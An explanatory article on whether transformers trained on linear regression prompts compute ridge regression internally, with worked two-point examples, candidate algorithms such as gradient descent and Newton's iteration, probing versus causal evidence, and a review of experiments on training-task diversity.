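# Do trained transformers compute ridge regression in context? Testing the claim with probes

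## What does it mean for a transformer to do ridge regression in context?

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to adapt to a new task from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model shown a few French words with their English translations can translate the next French word. Nobody can write down the correct procedure for translation, so it is hard to say what the model computes. Researchers therefore study how models fit a linear rule to a handful of data points in context, a problem that statisticians solved long ago.

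One standard solution to that problem is ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps the fitted weights small. After training on such problems, small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) predict about as well as ridge regression. They may carry out ridge regression internally, but showing this requires examining their intermediate steps, because very different calculations can produce the same number.

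### The task

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set up the experiment that much later work copies. For each prompt, they drew a new weight vector w and a set of inputs x from Gaussian distributions, then computed each output as y = w·x. The prompt lists the input-output pairs and ends with a new input, the query, whose output the network must predict.

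The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it never trained on text. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 such prompts, with squared error as the loss. Its weights are fixed after training, so any information about a new w has to come from the prompt, in a single pass through the layers.

The network must calculate something from the pairs in the prompt, not just look up a similar rule from its training. It was trained on about 32 million rules, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would leave a normalised squared error of about 0.2 in their 20-dimensional problem. The network's error was below 0.001 once the prompt held 40 pairs. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) still uses this setting, in an eight-dimensional version where the transformer outputs a whole distribution over the next value.

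A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) encodes each input and each output as a separate token. The first slot is reserved for outputs, so the input (1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0) and its output 1 becomes (1, 0, 0). Each layer of the network then revises one vector per token, and a token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

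Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It then takes the dot product of a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives one score per token. Softmax attention exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, then uses them as weights to average the value vectors and adds the result to the hidden state. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights, so the layer's output is a polynomial in its inputs. That makes it much easier to analyse, and much of the theory concerns it, though most trained transformers use softmax. Between attention steps, a small feed-forward network processes each hidden state separately.

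Because attention only reaches backwards, the network makes a prediction at every input in the prompt, each time from the pairs before it. The training loss includes all of these predictions. A prompt with 40 pairs therefore contains a series of regression problems that share one w.

### The formula and a two-point example

Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector y. Ridge regression then picks the weights

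w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

which minimise the squared error on the pairs plus λ times the squared length of w. The number λ is the regularisation strength. XᵀX is the covariance matrix (unnormalised here), (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ is the regularised inverse, and Xᵀy, the sum of the inputs weighted by their outputs, is the moment vector. At λ = 0 the method becomes ordinary least squares, or OLS, with the convention that the shortest weight vector wins when several fit exactly.

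For example, a prompt might contain two pairs, where the input (1, 0) has output 1 and the input (1, 1) has output 3. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the moment vector is 1·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (4, 3). OLS gives the weights (1, 2), which reproduce both outputs exactly. At λ = 1, ridge regression inverts the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The inverse has rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6), and multiplying it by (4, 3) gives the weights (1, 1).

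Let the query be (1, 1) again. OLS predicts 3, the output the prompt already lists for that input. Ridge regression predicts 2 because it treats the 3 as partly noise and pulls the answer towards zero.

The regularised inverse changes with every new pair. With λ = 1, the ridge weights before any pair are (0, 0), so the prediction for the first input is 0. After the first pair, the weights are (0.5, 0) and the prediction for the second input is 0.5. After both pairs, the weights are (1, 1) and the prediction for the third input is 2. A transformer that did ridge regression throughout the prompt would have to produce 0, 0.5 and 2 at the three input tokens.

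### Two orders of calculation

The ridge prediction for a query x is the product of x, the regularised inverse, and the moment vector. Either multiplication can be done first without changing the prediction, but the choice greatly affects what a researcher should expect to find inside the network.

If the network forms the weights first, it multiplies the moment vector by the regularised inverse to get (1, 1), then takes the dot product with the query (1, 1) to get 2. The weights depend only on the pairs, so they could already be present at the token of the last output, before the query arrives.

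Alternatively, the network can transform the query first. Applying the regularised inverse to the query (1, 1) gives the preconditioned query (0.2, 0.4), whose product with the moment vector is 0.2·4 + 0.4·3 = 2. The network never computes the fitted weights, which are also (1, 1), and it can compute the preconditioned query only once the query is available.

Attention layers suit the query-first order rather well. If the keys are the inputs of the two pairs and the values are their outputs, linear attention with the raw query (1, 1) produces scores of 1 and 2. Its output is 1·1 + 2·3 = 7, which is the query times the moment vector, without the inverse. If the query is instead (0.2, 0.4), the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and the output is 0.2·1 + 0.6·3 = 2, the ridge prediction. This version does not need to compute even the moment vector separately.

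von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proved that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate the preconditioned query, with an error that shrinks as layers are added. (Their formula has 1/λ where the one above has λ.) They call an optimisation procedure that a network acquires through training and runs inside its forward pass a mesa-optimiser. Two years later von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built the query-first order directly into a layer: a numerical solver finds the preconditioned query, and a standard form of linear attention does the rest. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters with it. That establishes the order as practical. It is no evidence about ordinary transformers, since the designers put the solver there by hand.

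Neither order requires the full regularised inverse. The weights (1, 1) solve the equations 3a + b = 4 and a + 2b = 3, which can be solved by elimination without computing an inverse matrix. The preconditioned query can be found the same way, with 1 and 1 on the right-hand side. In 20 dimensions, the weight vector has 20 entries while the regularised inverse has 210 distinct ones, so a network has some reason to avoid storing the inverse. Failing to find the inverse in a network would therefore not rule out ridge regression.

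### Why matching predictions are to be expected

Ridge regression has a second justification, from Bayesian statistics. Suppose each entry of w comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², and each output carries Gaussian noise of variance σ². Given the pairs in the prompt, the probability density of a candidate w is proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ² − ‖w‖²/2τ²).

Maximising this is the same as minimising ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², which is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The density is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean. Predicting from the mean minimises the expected squared error, so ridge regression with that λ is the best possible predictor for this task. Akyürek and colleagues used this result to interpret their trained networks, and *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives it again for its own setting. In the two-point example,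 λ = 1 is the right choice when the noise and the weights have equal variance. As the noise goes to zero, the best predictor becomes OLS. Garg and colleagues used prompts without noise, so they compared their network with least squares.

Matching ridge regression's predictions does not show how a network computes them. For any predictor, the expected squared error equals the error of the best predictor, here ridge regression, plus the mean squared gap between their predictions. The training loss therefore penalises only distance from the ridge predictions. A network that has trained well will match them whether it inverts a matrix, runs many steps of an approximate method, or uses a method no textbook describes. Discussing theorems on what transformers can represent, Zhao (2026) similarly points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a transformer can approximate a learning rule's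 output without storing w in any readable form.

The argument assumes an unlimited supply of Gaussian rules in training. With a finite list of rules, the best predictor instead averages the listed weight vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs in the prompt. If training used only the rules (1, 2) and (1, 1), equally often and with noise variance 1, the best answer to the query in the two-point example would be about 2.62, not 2.

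Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on such lists in eight dimensions. With up to about 64 rules, the networks behaved like the finite-list predictor and did poorly on new rules. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, additional training data moved them towards ridge regression, although the finite-list predictor would still have scored better on the training tasks. Something about the network or its training other than the loss therefore favours ridge-like predictions over the finite-list lookup, but the experiment does not show how the network computes them.

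### Three claims that need different evidence

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, credits Akyürek and colleagues with showing that transformers "can learn to implement the ridge regression estimator". The word "implement" covers at least three separate claims. Akyürek and colleagues themselves distinguished their networks' behaviour from the networks' inner workings, and called their evidence about the inner workings preliminary.

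The weakest claim, agreement, is that the network's predictions are close to those of ridge regression across many prompts. Testing it requires only the network's outputs. A researcher can compare predictions directly, or fix one prompt, collect the network's predictions for many queries, and fit a linear function to them. The fitted coefficients are the network's implied weights for that prompt. They summarise the network's behaviour and need not correspond to anything it computes internally. In the two-point example, a network that predicts exactly as ridge regression does has implied weights (1, 1) even if it follows the query-first order and never forms that vector.

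Decodability is the claim that an intermediate quantity, such as the fitted weights or the preconditioned query, can be recovered from the hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from a frozen network's hidden states. They run many prompts through the network, record the hidden states at some layer, calculate the quantity for each prompt with the formula, fit the probe on some of the prompts and measure its error on the rest. A low error means that the layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract. The choice of quantity also matters. Decoding the moment vector (4, 3) cannot show which order of calculation the network uses, because it fits both, while decoding (1, 1) points to one order and (0.2, 0.4) to the other.

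The strongest claim is that the network's prediction depends on the decoded quantity. Only an intervention can test that. In the two-point example, a researcher might locate the part of the hidden state that encodes the weights (1, 1) and overwrite it so that it encodes (1, 2). If the network uses the weights, its prediction for the query (1, 1) should move from 2 to 3. If the prediction stays at 2, the probe has decoded something that the prediction does not depend on, or that the network also stores elsewhere.

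In practice, a probe can decode information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the explicit distinction between decodability and use to 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe had identified and found that the probe's accuracy did not necessarily reflect how important that information was for the task.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) examines small transformers that predict closing brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth, but deleting the directions that encoded it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points. However, interventions inside the attention computation suggested that it does use the deleted directions,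 so the lack of effect from one kind of deletion is weaker evidence than it seems that those directions are irrelevant.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the same tokens, but it had no influence on the answer.

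## How could attention layers compute a regularised inverse?

Attention layers add and multiply, but inverting a matrix requires division. A transformer that does ridge regression has to work around this, and the known methods leave different quantities in the hidden states for a probe to detect.

Researchers have worked out four such methods by setting a transformer's weights by hand. Their proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

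The two-point example with λ = 1 is small enough to run all four on. The matrix to invert is A = XᵀX + I, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). As before, the moment vector is (4, 3) and the query is (1, 1). The ridge prediction is 2, and it can be computed from either the weights (1, 1) or the preconditioned query (0.2, 0.4).

### Gradient descent on the ridge loss

Gradient descent starts from a guess at the weights and repeatedly moves it in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For half the ridge loss, a step of size η is

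w ← w + η(Xᵀy − Aw).

The guess stops changing when Aw = Xᵀy, which is the equation that the ridge weights satisfy. Starting from zero with η = 0.4, the weights in the example after each of the first four steps are (1.6, 1.2), (0.8, 0.8), (1.12, 1.04) and (0.96, 0.96). The predictions for the query are 2.8, 1.6, 2.16 and 1.92.

Each step shrinks the distance to (1, 1) by a factor of 0.447. This factor comes from the eigenvalues of A, the amounts by which A stretches vectors along two perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues are about 3.62 and 1.38, and a step multiplies the error along each direction by 1 minus 0.4 times the eigenvalue, which gives −0.447 and 0.447. When the eigenvalues are further apart, no single step size shrinks the error quickly in every direction. The number of steps gradient descent needs therefore depends largely on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest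 eigenvalue to the smallest.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can take a gradient step on a single input-output pair with a constant number of layers and a hidden size proportional to the input dimension d. Their construction chains nine simple operations, one per layer, including copying the input to the token of its output, computing the residual w·x − y, and multiplying the residual by x. Attention only copies numbers between tokens, and the feed-forward networks multiply them using the curvature of their activation function, GeLU. For small a and b, GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is roughly a constant times ab.

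Each additional pair needs another round of layers, so the depth grows linearly with the number of pairs. One pass also uses each pair only once, which is generally not enough. In the two-point example, with a step size of 0.4 and the λ term applied at each pair, a single pass ends at (1.28, 1.04).

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made better use of attention by letting one layer sum over all the pairs. Each token stores a pair and a copy of the current weights. The weights act as the query, and each pair's residual is its score and its input is its value. At the weights (1.6, 1.2), the residuals are 0.6 and −0.2, and the layer computes 0.6·(1, 0) − 0.2·(1, 1) = (0.4, −0.2). Adding λw gives the full gradient (2, 1), and a step of 0.4 against it leads to (0.8, 0.8), as above.

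Their attention applies a ReLU, which cuts off negative numbers, in place of the softmax. Positive and negative residuals therefore need separate attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step within a layer), and three heads per layer suffice. To bring the prediction within ε of ridge regression, the construction uses

2κ·log(B/2ε) + 1

layers, rounded up. Here B is the largest input length times twice the largest length of the ridge weights. (Their loss averages over the n pairs, so their λ times n is the λ used here.) For ε = 0.01 in the two-point example, the formula gives 29 layers. That is an upper bound, and seven steps of size 0.4 already achieve the same accuracy.

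In this construction, a probe should find the current weights at every token. Bai and colleagues proved that the second-to-last layer holds a close approximation of the ridge weights, and only the last layer multiplies them by the query.

However, gradient descent can run without storing weights. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one head of linear attention can take a full gradient step while each token stores only its current prediction w·x. A probe for w could therefore fail on a network that does gradient descent. Stacking these layers works less well in a causal transformer, because tokens can attend only backwards and so the residuals in the next layer come from different weight vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues call the result biased and expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

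### Updating the inverse one pair at a time

The covariance matrix is a sum with one term xxᵀ for each pair. The Sherman–Morrison formula shows how an inverse changes when one such term joins the sum. If M is the current inverse and x the new input, the new inverse is

M − (Mx)(Mx)ᵀ / (1 + x·Mx).

The only division is by a single number. Akyürek and colleagues perform it with layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales each hidden state.

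With no pairs, A is λI, so in the example M starts as the identity. The first input is (1, 0), so Mx is (1, 0) and the divisor is 2. The updated M has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). For the second input, (1, 1), Mx is (0.5, 1) and the divisor is 2.5. Subtracting the matrix with rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) leaves the rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). The two updates give the exact regularised inverse, with no step size to tune.

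Akyürek and colleagues' theorem covers only the first of these updates, which starts from the fixed matrix I/λ. For later updates, a network would also have to carry the updated inverse forward and accumulate the moment vector. They expect the required depth to grow at least in proportion to the number of pairs. One update takes a little over a dozen operations, each using one layer, so a prompt with 40 pairs would require hundreds of layers. Von Oswald and colleagues use the same recursion inside a purpose-built attention layer, and note that this layer must process the tokens in order, which makes training slow on current hardware.

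The method also needs a wide network, because the hidden state has to hold whole matrices. The layout in the proof uses 3d² + 5d + 3 entries, or 1,303 for 20-dimensional inputs, whereas the gradient step needs about 80. Trained networks seem to need less width than the proof uses. Akyürek and colleagues found ridge-like predictions for eight-dimensional inputs at hidden sizes from 16 upwards. The regularised inverse for these inputs is an 8 × 8 symmetric matrix with 36 distinct entries, so the smallest networks cannot have stored it at one token with one entry per coordinate.

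If a trained network used Sherman–Morrison updates, a probe at each pair should find the regularised inverse for the prompt up to that point. This inverse should appear in deeper layers for later pairs.

### Solving for the preconditioned query

If the network transforms the query first, it needs only the vector A⁻¹x. For an ordinary number a between 0 and 2, 1/a equals the infinite sum 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …. The Neumann series is the matrix version of this sum. Applied to the query, it reads

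A⁻¹x = x + (I − A)x + (I − A)²x + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by I − A, so a network can build up the sum without storing a matrix. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues starts from this idea.

The plain series diverges on the two-point example because it converges only if every eigenvalue of A lies between 0 and 2, and the larger one here is 3.62. Along the corresponding eigenvector, each term is 2.62 times as large as the one before and has the opposite sign. The first four partial sums are (1, 1), (−2, −1), (6, 4) and (−15, −9).

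Richardson iteration fixes the problem by adding a step size α:

z ← z + α(x − Az).

With α = 1, it is the plain Neumann series. With α = 0.4, starting from zero, the estimates are (0.4, 0.4), (0.16, 0.32), (0.24, 0.40) and (0.192, 0.384). They approach the preconditioned query (0.2, 0.4), and the error again shrinks by a factor of 0.447 per step.

Linear attention can compute XᵀXz, the main part of each step, because this product is a sum over the inputs in the prompt, each weighted by its dot product with z. The layer uses z as the attention query and the inputs as both keys and values. For z = (0.4, 0.4), the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, and the output is 0.4·(1, 0) + 0.8·(1, 1) = (1.2, 0.8). Adding λz gives Az = (1.6, 1.2). The update is then (0.4, 0.4) + 0.4·(−0.6, −0.2) = (0.16, 0.32).

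Each step takes one layer. A final layer then produces the prediction, using z as the query and the outputs as values. The computation runs in parallel for every position in the prompt, and the hidden size is a small multiple of d. The recursion printed in the paper mistakenly adds the previous estimate where the series needs the original query. The simplest fix is for each token to keep a copy of its query, which requires d more entries.

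The paper also gives a faster variant, Chebyshev iteration, which changes the step size from layer to layer and adds a fraction of the previous change to each new one. In the example, two Chebyshev steps give (0.178, 0.356) and leave 11% of the error, compared with 20% after two Richardson steps.

In both variants, the step sizes are part of the trained weights, so they cannot adapt to the prompt. A step of 0.4 works only while all eigenvalues of A are below 5. A third pair with the input (2, 0) would raise the largest eigenvalue above 7, and the same layers would diverge. Attention that averages over the pairs, as in Bai and colleagues' construction, reduces this problem because its output does not grow with the number of pairs.

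Multiplying the four Richardson estimates by the moment vector gives the predictions 2.8, 1.6, 2.16 and 1.92, the same as those from gradient descent on the weights. Both methods apply the same polynomial in A, one to the query and the other to the moment vector, so even a layer-by-layer comparison of predictions cannot distinguish them. A probe might distinguish them, because after two steps one network would contain (0.8, 0.8) and the other (0.16, 0.32).

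### Newton's iteration

Newton's iteration starts from a rough estimate M of the inverse and improves the whole matrix at once:

M ← 2M − MAM.

The residual I − AM measures how far M is from the true inverse, and each update squares it. In the two-point example, the starting matrix M = 0.4·I has a residual of size 0.447. Three updates reduce it to 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.0016. After the first update, M is 0.8 times the true inverse, with rows (0.32, −0.16) and (−0.16, 0.48). After the second, it is 0.96 times the true inverse.

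The predictions start at 2.8, then become 1.6, 1.92 and 1.997. Gradient descent with step size 0.4 makes the same predictions after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. From this starting point, Newton's iteration follows the path of gradient descent, but each update doubles the number of steps covered.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that trained transformers converge at about Newton's rate. In its comparison of the two methods, the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to κ·log(1/ε), while the number of Newton updates grows only like log κ + log log(1/ε). For 40 pairs with Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions and a λ near zero, the eigenvalues of A typically run from about 3.4 to 117. If the step sizes suit those eigenvalues, reducing the error to 1% in every direction takes 79 gradient steps, 16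 Chebyshev steps or 7 Newton updates.

According to Fu and colleagues, a transformer with a hidden size proportional to d can run k updates in k layers plus a constant number of extra layers. An earlier construction by Giannou and colleagues needed 13 layers per update.

The network can run the iteration in a hidden size proportional to d, even though M has d² entries, by spreading M over the tokens. The token of each input xᵢ can store only the vector Mxᵢ. For OLS, the case Fu and colleagues treat, A is XᵀX, and MAMx is the sum of the vectors Mxᵢ, each weighted by its dot product with the query x. A single attention step can compute this sum.

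Ridge regression adds the term λM²x, which this step does not compute. One remedy is to start the prompt with d dummy pairs whose inputs are √λ times each unit vector and whose outputs are zero. Least squares on the extended prompt is then ridge regression on the original. Another problem is that early tokens in a causal network attend to fewer inputs than the query token does, so they cannot compute the same M.

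A probe should therefore find different quantities depending on the version. A network that keeps M at one token would contain a scaled-down copy of the regularised inverse that grows more accurate with depth. The spread-out version would contain Mxᵢ at each input and an approximation of the preconditioned query at the query token. Richardson iteration also produces this approximation, so finding it does not show which method a network uses. The rate at which the approximation improves across layers is more informative.

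### The limit on a single linear-attention layer

All of these methods need several layers. Linear attention cannot avoid this, because a single layer's output is a polynomial in its inputs, whereas the ridge prediction is a ratio of polynomials. For instance, with a single one-dimensional pair (x₁, y₁), the ridge prediction at x is x·x₁y₁/(x₁² + λ), which no polynomial equals for every x₁.

When w and −w are equally likely in training, the terms of the layer's polynomial that can lower its error all combine into the form

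xᵀΓXᵀy,

where Γ is a matrix made from the layer's weights. This is one step of gradient descent from zero, with Γ in place of the step size. Researchers call Γ a preconditioner. It takes the place of the regularised inverse in the ridge formula, but it stays the same for every prompt. Additional heads do not help, because their matrices simply add up to another fixed Γ.

For Gaussian tasks, the best Γ follows from a short calculation. If each input has d independent entries with variance 1 and each prompt has n pairs, the layer should multiply the moment vector by

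1/(n + d + 1 + λ).

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best Γ is the inverse of (n + 1)C + (tr C + λ)I, where C is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs and tr C is the sum of its diagonal entries. The covariance matrix of an average prompt is nC, so the layer in effect learns a regularised inverse for the average prompt, with extra regularisation to allow for differences between prompts.

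This makes predictions much less accurate unless prompts are long. With equal variances, the best single layer's squared error is (d + 1 + λ)/(n + d + 1 + λ) times the error from always predicting zero. For 40 noise-free pairs in 20 dimensions, that ratio is 34%, while OLS makes no error. Reducing it to 1% would take about 2,100 pairs.

Training results are consistent with this analysis. Fu and colleagues cite a proof by Mahankali and colleagues that gradient descent is a global optimum for a single layer of linear attention. von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers to predict the next state of randomly drawn linear systems, which is also a least-squares problem. The trained layers matched one gradient step with a tuned step size and starting weights almost exactly. A layer designed to solve the least-squares problem did much better, so the ordinary linear attention layers were not already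 solving it.

### A 2026 claim of exact ridge regression

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) nevertheless claims that a single layer of linear attention, trained to its optimum on Gaussian tasks, performs exactly ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². The paper builds a theory of robustness on this lemma, including the result that larger models tolerate larger shifts in the task distribution.

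The two-point example shows that the lemma is false as stated. Multiplying every input and output in the prompt by 10 raises the ridge prediction from 2 to 2.98, close to the OLS prediction of 3, because a λ of 1 hardly matters next to such large inputs. The moment vector and the layer's prediction xᵀΓXᵀy both become 100 times as large, so a layer that predicted 2 would now predict 200.

Zhang and colleagues begin their proof with a result they credit to Ahn and colleagues, that one linear-attention layer takes one step of gradient descent on a regularised loss. They then note that ridge regression minimises this loss and conclude that the layer computes the ridge prediction. This is a mistake, because a single step does not generally reach the minimum. In the two-point example, the first step, of size 0.4, gives a prediction of 2.8.

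The paper's other evidence does not show that the lemma is true. Zhang and colleagues list it among the results they checked with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Since the lemma fails on a simple example, the formal version must either state something different or assume what it was meant to prove. Zhang and colleagues also report that their risk bound held in all 189 settings of a numerical test, but that test simulated ridge regression directly, so it could not show whether attention behaves like ridge regression.

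The claim is partly true for long prompts. When n is much larger than d and the inputs vary equally in all directions, XᵀX is close to nI, so a fixed multiple of the moment vector approximates the ridge weights. For prompts of moderate length, only a deeper network, or one with a different kind of layer, can approximate ridge regression.

### What each method predicts

The table lists what a probe could find under each method and how fast the error should fall with depth. The fourth column gives the fraction of the initial error that remains in the two-point example. The last column refers to the earlier case of 40 pairs in 20 dimensions.

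| Method | Depth and hidden size | Quantity in the hidden states | Error left, two-point example | Steps to 1% error, 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the weights | One layer per step plus one; size proportional to d | Current weights, or only the current prediction w·x | 0.447, 0.2, 0.089, 0.04 after 1 to 4 steps | 79 |
| Richardson iteration | One layer per step plus one; size proportional to d | Approximate preconditioned query | 0.447, 0.2, 0.089, 0.04 after 1 to 4 steps | 79 |
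| Chebyshev iteration | One layer per step plus one; size proportional to d | Approximate preconditioned query | 0.447, 0.111, 0.026, 0.006 after 1 to 4 steps | 16 |
| Newton's iteration | One layer per update plus a constant; size proportional to d | Approximate inverse M, or Mxᵢ at each input | 0.447 at the start, then 0.2, 0.04, 0.0016 | 7 |
| Sherman–Morrison updates | About a dozen layers per pair; size proportional to d² | Exact inverse for the pairs so far | None after 2 updates | 40, then exact |
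| Single linear-attention layer | One layer; size proportional to d | Moment vector times a fixed matrix | Depends on the trained Γ | Never reaches it |

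## Do trained transformers predict as ridge regression would?

Deep transformers make almost the same predictions as ridge regression with the best λ when the problems are like those in training. But their squared errors can grow a million times more than those of ridge regression would when the problems differ from training only in scale. This pattern rules out some of the candidate algorithms.

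### Two measures of agreement

Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement between two methods in two ways. The squared prediction difference is the squared gap between the methods' predictions for the same prompt and query, averaged over many prompts and queries. To calculate the distance between implied weights, they fitted a linear function to each method's predictions for one prompt, took the squared distance between the two functions' coefficients, and averaged it over prompts.

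In the two-point example, OLS has the weights (1, 2) and ridge regression with λ = 1 has (1, 1), so the squared distance between the weights is 1. The two predictions differ by 1 at the query (1, 1) and agree at the query (1, 0). Their squared difference, averaged over standard Gaussian queries, is also 1. For such queries, this average always equals the squared distance between the weights if both methods are linear in the query.

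The two measures can differ when a network's predictions are curved. Suppose the ridge weights are (1, 1) and the network predicts a + b + 0.5(a² − 1) for the query (a, b). The linear fit averages out the last term, so the implied weights are also (1, 1) and their distance from the ridge weights is zero. The squared prediction difference is 0.5 because it includes this curvature, which the implied weights miss. However, the prediction difference alone does not show whether a gap comes from curvature or from the wrong weights.

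Both measures are averages over the prompts the researcher samples. If those prompts come from the training distribution, neither measure shows what the network does on prompts outside that distribution.

### Agreement on noise-free problems

In one of the first comparisons of errors, Garg and colleagues found that their network did about as well as least squares in 20 dimensions at every prompt length they tested. They divided squared errors by the dimension, so a network that always predicted zero would score 1. With 20 pairs, least squares recovers the rule exactly and scores 0, while the network scored 0.02.

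Two methods can have similar errors and still make different predictions, so Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions directly. They drew weights and inputs from standard Gaussians in eight dimensions, with 40 pairs per prompt and no noise. They searched over depths, hidden sizes and numbers of attention heads, and picked the network with the lowest validation loss. It had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 heads, and was trained for 500,000 steps.

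The network was within 0.01 of OLS on both measures, again divided by the dimension, for almost any number of pairs. It matched other methods much less closely, including one step of gradient descent, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, and averages over the three nearest inputs.

A gap of 0.01 is 1% of the variance of the outputs, so the network's predictions could still differ from those of OLS by a tenth of a typical output. The network's agreement with OLS is more informative on short prompts than on long ones. With 40 noise-free pairs in eight dimensions, ridge regression with λ = 1 also comes within about 0.001 of OLS, so a match there is only weak evidence about λ. With eight pairs, XᵀX has some very small eigenvalues, and the gap between the same two methods is more than 0.1.

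With fewer than eight pairs, many weight vectors fit the prompt exactly. For example, if a two-dimensional prompt contains only the input (1, 1) with output 3, any two weights that add up to 3 fit. OLS picks the shortest such vector, the minimum-norm solution (1.5, 1.5), and predicts 1.5 for the query (1, 0). Akyürek and colleagues found that their network's predictions consistently followed the minimum-norm solution.

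The training loss explains why the network's predictions match the minimum-norm solution. The training weights came from a Gaussian centred on zero, so in any direction that the prompt has not covered, positive and negative weights are equally likely and the best guess is zero. Gradient descent that starts from zero also ends at the minimum-norm solution, because every step adds a combination of the inputs in the prompt. The match is therefore not evidence that the network inverts a matrix.

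The closest match varied with the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though still not close to it. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to OLS. None of these prompts contained noise, so OLS was always the best predictor, and the shallower networks fell short of it because they could not do enough computation.

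For any given prompt, the predictions of OLS and ridge regression are exactly linear in the query. In an appendix, however, Akyürek and colleagues report that a linear function fitted the network's predictions imperfectly when prompts were short, and that the fit improved gradually as they added pairs. They concluded that the functions the network produces are not purely linear.

The effect may be small in absolute terms. After one pair, seven of the eight directions are still unknown, so OLS predictions have a normalised variance of only 1/8. Curvature with a mean square of 0.01 would then account for about 7% of the variance in the network's predictions, and the network could still be within 0.01 of OLS. But a network that computed the ridge formula exactly would have no curvature.

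When the outputs are noisy, the networks follow ridge regression with a larger λ, which the next section examines.

### How many rules does training need?

In those experiments, every training prompt had a new weight vector. Raventós and colleagues instead drew the vectors from a finite list, and only networks trained on a long enough list came to make predictions similar to those of ridge regression.

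The main network had 8 layers, a hidden size of 128 and 2 heads. Each prompt had up to 16 pairs with eight-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.25, so the best ridge predictor for new rules had λ = 0.25. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts each, or 128 million prompts. At the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 rules, each rule therefore appeared in about 4,000 to 8,000 prompts, with fresh inputs each time.

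Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by doubling or quadrupling the batch size, with the list fixed, and checking whether the extra data moved the network towards or away from ridge regression. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold.

The same result could appear if the networks with long lists had not trained long enough to memorise them. To check this, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 4 layers and a hidden size of 64, for two million steps. Its threshold was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and the longer training did not change it. With up to 1,024 rules, the network approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away again. This turning point came later for longer lists, roughly in proportion to the number of rules to the power 0.47. With more than 1,024 rules, the network kept approaching ridge regression until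 the end of the run, well past the turning point extrapolated from the shorter lists.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network stores a blurred version of the list. They built a predictor that replaces each listed rule with a Gaussian cloud around it, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new rules. The network still outperformed this predictor. They also tested the network on rules halfway between pairs of training rules. A network trained on 32 rules did no better on these than the finite-list predictor, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

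Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rises only moderately with the dimension. It was roughly 2¹⁴ rules in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, or about 2,000 rules per dimension. The number of rules needed to cover the space of possible rules densely grows exponentially with the dimension, so the threshold's slower growth is further evidence that the networks do not simply look up a similar rule.

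*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* later derived a similar transition for a single layer of linear attention. It analyses the layer as the dimension d grows large, with the prompt length and the number of rules growing in proportion to d and the number of training prompts in proportion to d². The layer memorises the training rules when there are few and solves new problems when there are many, and the threshold is proportional to d. Experiments with full softmax transformers showed scaling consistent with the theory.

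The linear growth in this model comes from how the list of rules affects training. A layer that computes xᵀΓXᵀy has a squared error that is quadratic in w, so the list affects training only through the average of wwᵀ over the rules. Once there are many more rules than dimensions, this average is close to its value for an unlimited supply of rules, and training produces nearly the same layer. A deep transformer can store much more about the list than one average, which may be why its threshold is so much higher.

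The paper also states that linear attention above the threshold reaches the error of the best predictor. That can be true only for prompts much longer than the dimension, because a single layer otherwise retains a substantial part of the initial error, by the calculation in the previous section.

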